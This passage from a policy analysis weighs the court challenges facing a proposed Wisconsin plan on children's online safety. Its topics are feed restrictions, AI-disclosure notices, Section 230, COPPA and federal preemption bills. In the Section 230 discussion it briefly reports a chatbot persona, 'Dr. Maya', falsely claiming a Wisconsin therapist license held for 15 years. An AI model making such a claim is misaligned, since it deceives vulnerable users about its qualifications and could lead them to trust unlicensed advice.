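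Of the laws on feeds, California's 2024 act has fared best in court. The Ninth Circuit let it take effect while the trade group NetChoice's challenge continued (Batt and Dinçer, 2025, *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*). The judges reasoned that whether a feed expresses anything depends on how it works, and that NetChoice could not show this for all its members at once. Google, Meta and TikTok each filed their own suit two months later (Batt and Dinçer, 2025, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*), probably for that reason.

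Google, Meta and TikTok sued in November 2026 to block California's AB 1709, which Governor Newsom had signed on September 10. The law defines an addictive feed as one that uses information about a user or device to select or rank user-generated posts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law Restricting Addictive Social*. Google says personalization helps young viewers find videos suited to their age. TikTok said the law restricts a kind of curation that bookstores and television networks also practice, according to NewsBreak's *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*.

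A bookstore that rearranged its shelves for each child, based on how long she had looked at each cover, would be a closer comparison than TikTok's. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court held that platforms engage in expression when they arrange posts by their own standards, but it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond solely to what users do. The California cases may answer that question. Crowley's ban would be harder to defend than AB 1709 because it would also cover 16- and 17-year-olds.

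Vague wording is another legal risk. In Arkansas, the judge found that NetChoice would probably succeed in showing that the "addictive practices" rule was too vague, and that the other provisions would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, according to Biometric Update's *NetChoice wins in Arkansas, but faces forever war against age assurance*. Crowley's phrase "engagement-maximizing" is open to the same vagueness challenge, unlike "autoplay," which has a widely understood meaning.

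Crowley's proposed ban on night-time and school-day notifications resembles a rule in California's 2024 act. A trial judge blocked that rule because a sports website could send a child an alert at hours when Facebook could not send the same one. A Wisconsin bill could avoid this problem by covering notifications from every kind of app, including companion apps.

The Indiana case matters most for Wisconsin because the Seventh Circuit hears appeals from both states, and its ruling would bind Wisconsin's federal trial courts. National Law Review's *Indiana Social Media Law Faces First Amendment Challenge* reports that NetChoice objects to the age checks, the consent rule and the restrictions on feeds. Someone drafting Wisconsin's legislation might reasonably wait for at least the first decision.

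States can also get some of these limits without passing a law. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state and agreed to a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18, night-time restrictions and fewer notifications during school hours, International Business Times UK reported. A company that agrees to such limits is unlikely to challenge them in court. But the settlement binds only Meta, and YouTube and TikTok did not join.

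### Notices, false credentials and advertising

A rule that requires a company to say something can also violate the First Amendment. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts are more lenient when the law requires a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own product. The statement "You are talking to an AI" closely fits that description.

Requiring a warning that the product is harmful is legally riskier. Stempel reports in *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'* that a federal judge blocked Colorado's social media warnings in November 2025 and that NetChoice sued New York over a similar law a year later. NetChoice objects partly to the interruption, because New York's labels reappear after hours of use and users can't skip them. Companies could raise the same objection to a chatbot notice that repeats every three hours.

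The ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals should also survive if it covers only claims that a user would take seriously. The First Amendment gives little protection to lies that help sell a service, but it protects fiction, so a ban that stopped a chatbot from playing a doctor in a story would be open to challenge.

Crowley's ban on surveillance advertising faces more legal risk. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records in marketing drugs to doctors. Vermont let others use the same records for other purposes, which the Court saw as discrimination against marketers. Crowley's ban would likewise single out advertising. Wisconsin could reduce the risk by restricting other uses of the data as well, or by limiting the ban to minors.

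### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It overrides conflicting state laws, including any that Wisconsin passes. It does not protect the person who created the information, so it would not help anyone who makes or shares AI-generated sexual images of children.

Section 230 could greatly weaken the parents' right to sue. The mother in Green Bay whose daughter watched dieting videos would be suing over videos that other users made. She could argue that the app's design caused the harm, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Daniel v. Armslist* (2019). The plaintiff, whose mother had died in a 2012 shooting at a Brookfield spa, sued the website where the killer had found his gun, arguing that its design made illegal purchases easy. The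 court held that Section 230 barred her claims because they would still make the site liable for other people's posts.

Other courts have been more receptive. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not cover them. Companies invoke the First Amendment by saying their feeds are their own expression, but they also invoke Section 230 by saying the content belongs to other people. These claims aren't strictly contradictory, since an editor can arrange other people's work, but *Anderson* shows that a court may make a company choose between the two defenses.

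Scam ads raise the same problem, because scammers, not the platforms, write them. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred negligence and unfair competition claims over scam ads on Facebook, although users could still sue over promises that Meta itself had made. Crowley's penalties for companies that knowingly profit from such ads would face the same Section 230 objection. His requirement to verify advertisers' identities is less vulnerable, because a company could violate it without publishing any false ads.

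Section 230 may not protect a chatbot's own words, because it covers only information from another "content provider." The statute defines that term to include anyone responsible even in part for creating the information, and a company that trained a model and wrote its instructions seems at least partly responsible for what the model produces. Companies can reply that the model recombines text that other people wrote and responds to what the user typed. That argument is plausible when a chatbot quotes a news article, but much less so when it makes up a medical license. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 oral argument that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230's protection, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

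In the Eau Claire conversation with "Dr. Maya," the label "therapist" was written by another user, so Section 230 might protect the company from liability for the label alone. But the model produced the claim to have held a Wisconsin license for 15 years, and the company would have a hard time blaming anyone else for that.

### COPPA's clause on state laws

COPPA, the children's privacy law from which Crowley took his age limit, bars states from imposing liability for activities it covers if that liability would be "inconsistent" with its own treatment of them. The Ninth Circuit read this narrowly in *Jones v. Google* (2022), allowing state claims over conduct that COPPA also forbids, because a law that supplements COPPA doesn't contradict it. That ruling doesn't bind courts in Wisconsin, but its reasoning is sensible.

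On that reading, strict privacy defaults for children should be allowed. Companies would have a better argument against an outright ban on companion apps for children under 13, because COPPA lets parents consent to data collection and a ban would make that consent useless. Wisconsin could answer that COPPA governs what companies do with a child's data, not whether a product is suitable for the child, and it would probably win.

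### The White House and state AI laws

After the Senate stripped the proposed 10-year moratorium from the 2025 tax bill, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws himself. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

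The order directed White House advisers to draft a national AI law for Congress and told them not to propose preempting state child-safety protections. This exception is of limited help to Crowley because it applies only to the advisers' proposal. The order's sections on lawsuits and broadband money contain no such exception.

The administration has also opposed a state bill that included child protections. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish child protection plans for popular chatbots, along with broader safety plans. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in February 2026, and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House may have objected to the broader plans, which Crowley isn't proposing.

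An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department joined the litigation over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado rewrote the act before any judge ruled. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement asserting that federal law already preempts laws like Colorado's when they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. Wisconsin's more immediate risk is losing broadband money, which the administration can threaten to withhold without first winning a case.

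### Bills in Congress

The KIDS Act, which the House passed in June, is the federal bill closest to Crowley's chatbot rules. Besides its disclosure rule, it would require chatbots to advise children to take a break after three hours and bar them from posing as licensed professionals, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*.

Members of Congress disagree about how the act would affect state law. Senator Maria Cantwell said its preemption language would have prevented the landmark social media cases in California, while Representative Frank Pallone said it was written to let states pass stronger laws, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service, whose analysis is closer to Pallone's view, the act would override only conflicting state laws and would preserve state product liability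 law and any state law that gives minors greater protection. On that reading, the act would allow a limit on companion apps for children under 13.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) would raise COPPA's definition of a child from under 13 to under 14. Crowley's age limit would then no longer match the federal one, which it presumably came from.

The Senate prefers its own Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that affect minors. Shortly before the election, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it without a recorded vote, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. In June, the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, was still waiting for a vote by the full Senate. Senator John Curtis's chatbot bill would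 require annual safety audits and preserve state laws that are at least as protective, according to his office's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026).

Two other bills concern a national standard for AI as a whole. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Crowley's plan might escape preemption because it regulates how companies offer chatbots to the public, but a company would surely argue that a rule about a chatbot's behavior is a rule about its development.

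The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It covers only developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and it would stop states from adding certain transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It expressly keeps state protections for minors. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is rewriting it to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

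Any of these bills that hasn't become law by January 3, 2027, the day before Crowley takes office, will expire with the current Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which makes a broad ban on state AI laws unlikely, although President Trump can still veto bills.

Technology companies will keep asking for one national standard. At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that some states require age verification while restricting the data companies could use for it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His complaint is reasonable, and Wisconsin could help by accepting the same age signals as California.

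### Wisconsin's bipartisan defense of state authority

In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the Great American AI Act's three-year freeze. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court." *Wisconsin Republicans And Democrat Unite To Defend State AI Authority* (Podeszwa, 2026) reports that five of the signers were from Wisconsin, including only one Democrat, Representative Clinton Anderson of Beloit.

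Anderson said AI had not yet become "a horrible partisan issue" in Wisconsin, and objected to the federal government using broadband money as leverage. Representative Adam Neylon, a Republican from the Pewaukee area, agreed that Congress should not be "tying the hands of the people closest to these issues." Both would still like a national standard.

Crowley's plan did not exist yet, so neither was defending it, and Neylon's priorities were health care and privacy. But Republicans who want Wisconsin to keep its power to regulate AI can't easily oppose a chatbot bill by arguing that regulation should be left to the federal government.

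### From safest to most exposed

The ranking below is a judgment call because the plan has no bill text. A ruling in the Indiana or California cases could change the ranking.

1. Money for enforcement agencies and fraud victims. It restricts no speech and conflicts with no federal law.
2. Tougher penalties for AI-generated sexual images of children. The law is strongest on altered images of real children and on sharing. Even xAI, in its suit against Minnesota, does not contest the state's interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of real people without consent, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's xAI sues to stop Minnesota law banning nudification technology*. Penalties for making virtual CSAM at home are riskier after *Anderegg*.
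3. The ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals. It targets false claims, and Section 230 probably doesn't cover a chatbot's own words.
4. Notices that a chatbot is an AI. They are short and true, though frequent interruptions would give companies something to attack.
5. Strict privacy settings and limits on notifications. These can apply regardless of content, but the state would have to justify any apps it left out.
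6. The limit on companion apps for children under 13. The state has a strong interest and little evidence, and courts have yet to rule on such a law. A flat ban that made every adult prove their age would be the riskiest version.
7. Penalties for scam ads. Fraud has no constitutional protection, but Section 230 may shield the platform that published the ad.
8. The ban on surveillance advertising. It covers adults and singles out marketing, as Vermont's law did in *Sorrell*.
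9. The ban on engagement-maximizing feeds for minors. Companies are already suing over a narrower version in California.
10. Parents' suits over recommended content. They face Section 230 and the First Amendment together, and Wisconsin's own supreme court has read Section 230 broadly. A suit over autoplay, which has nothing to do with what a video says, would have a much better chance.
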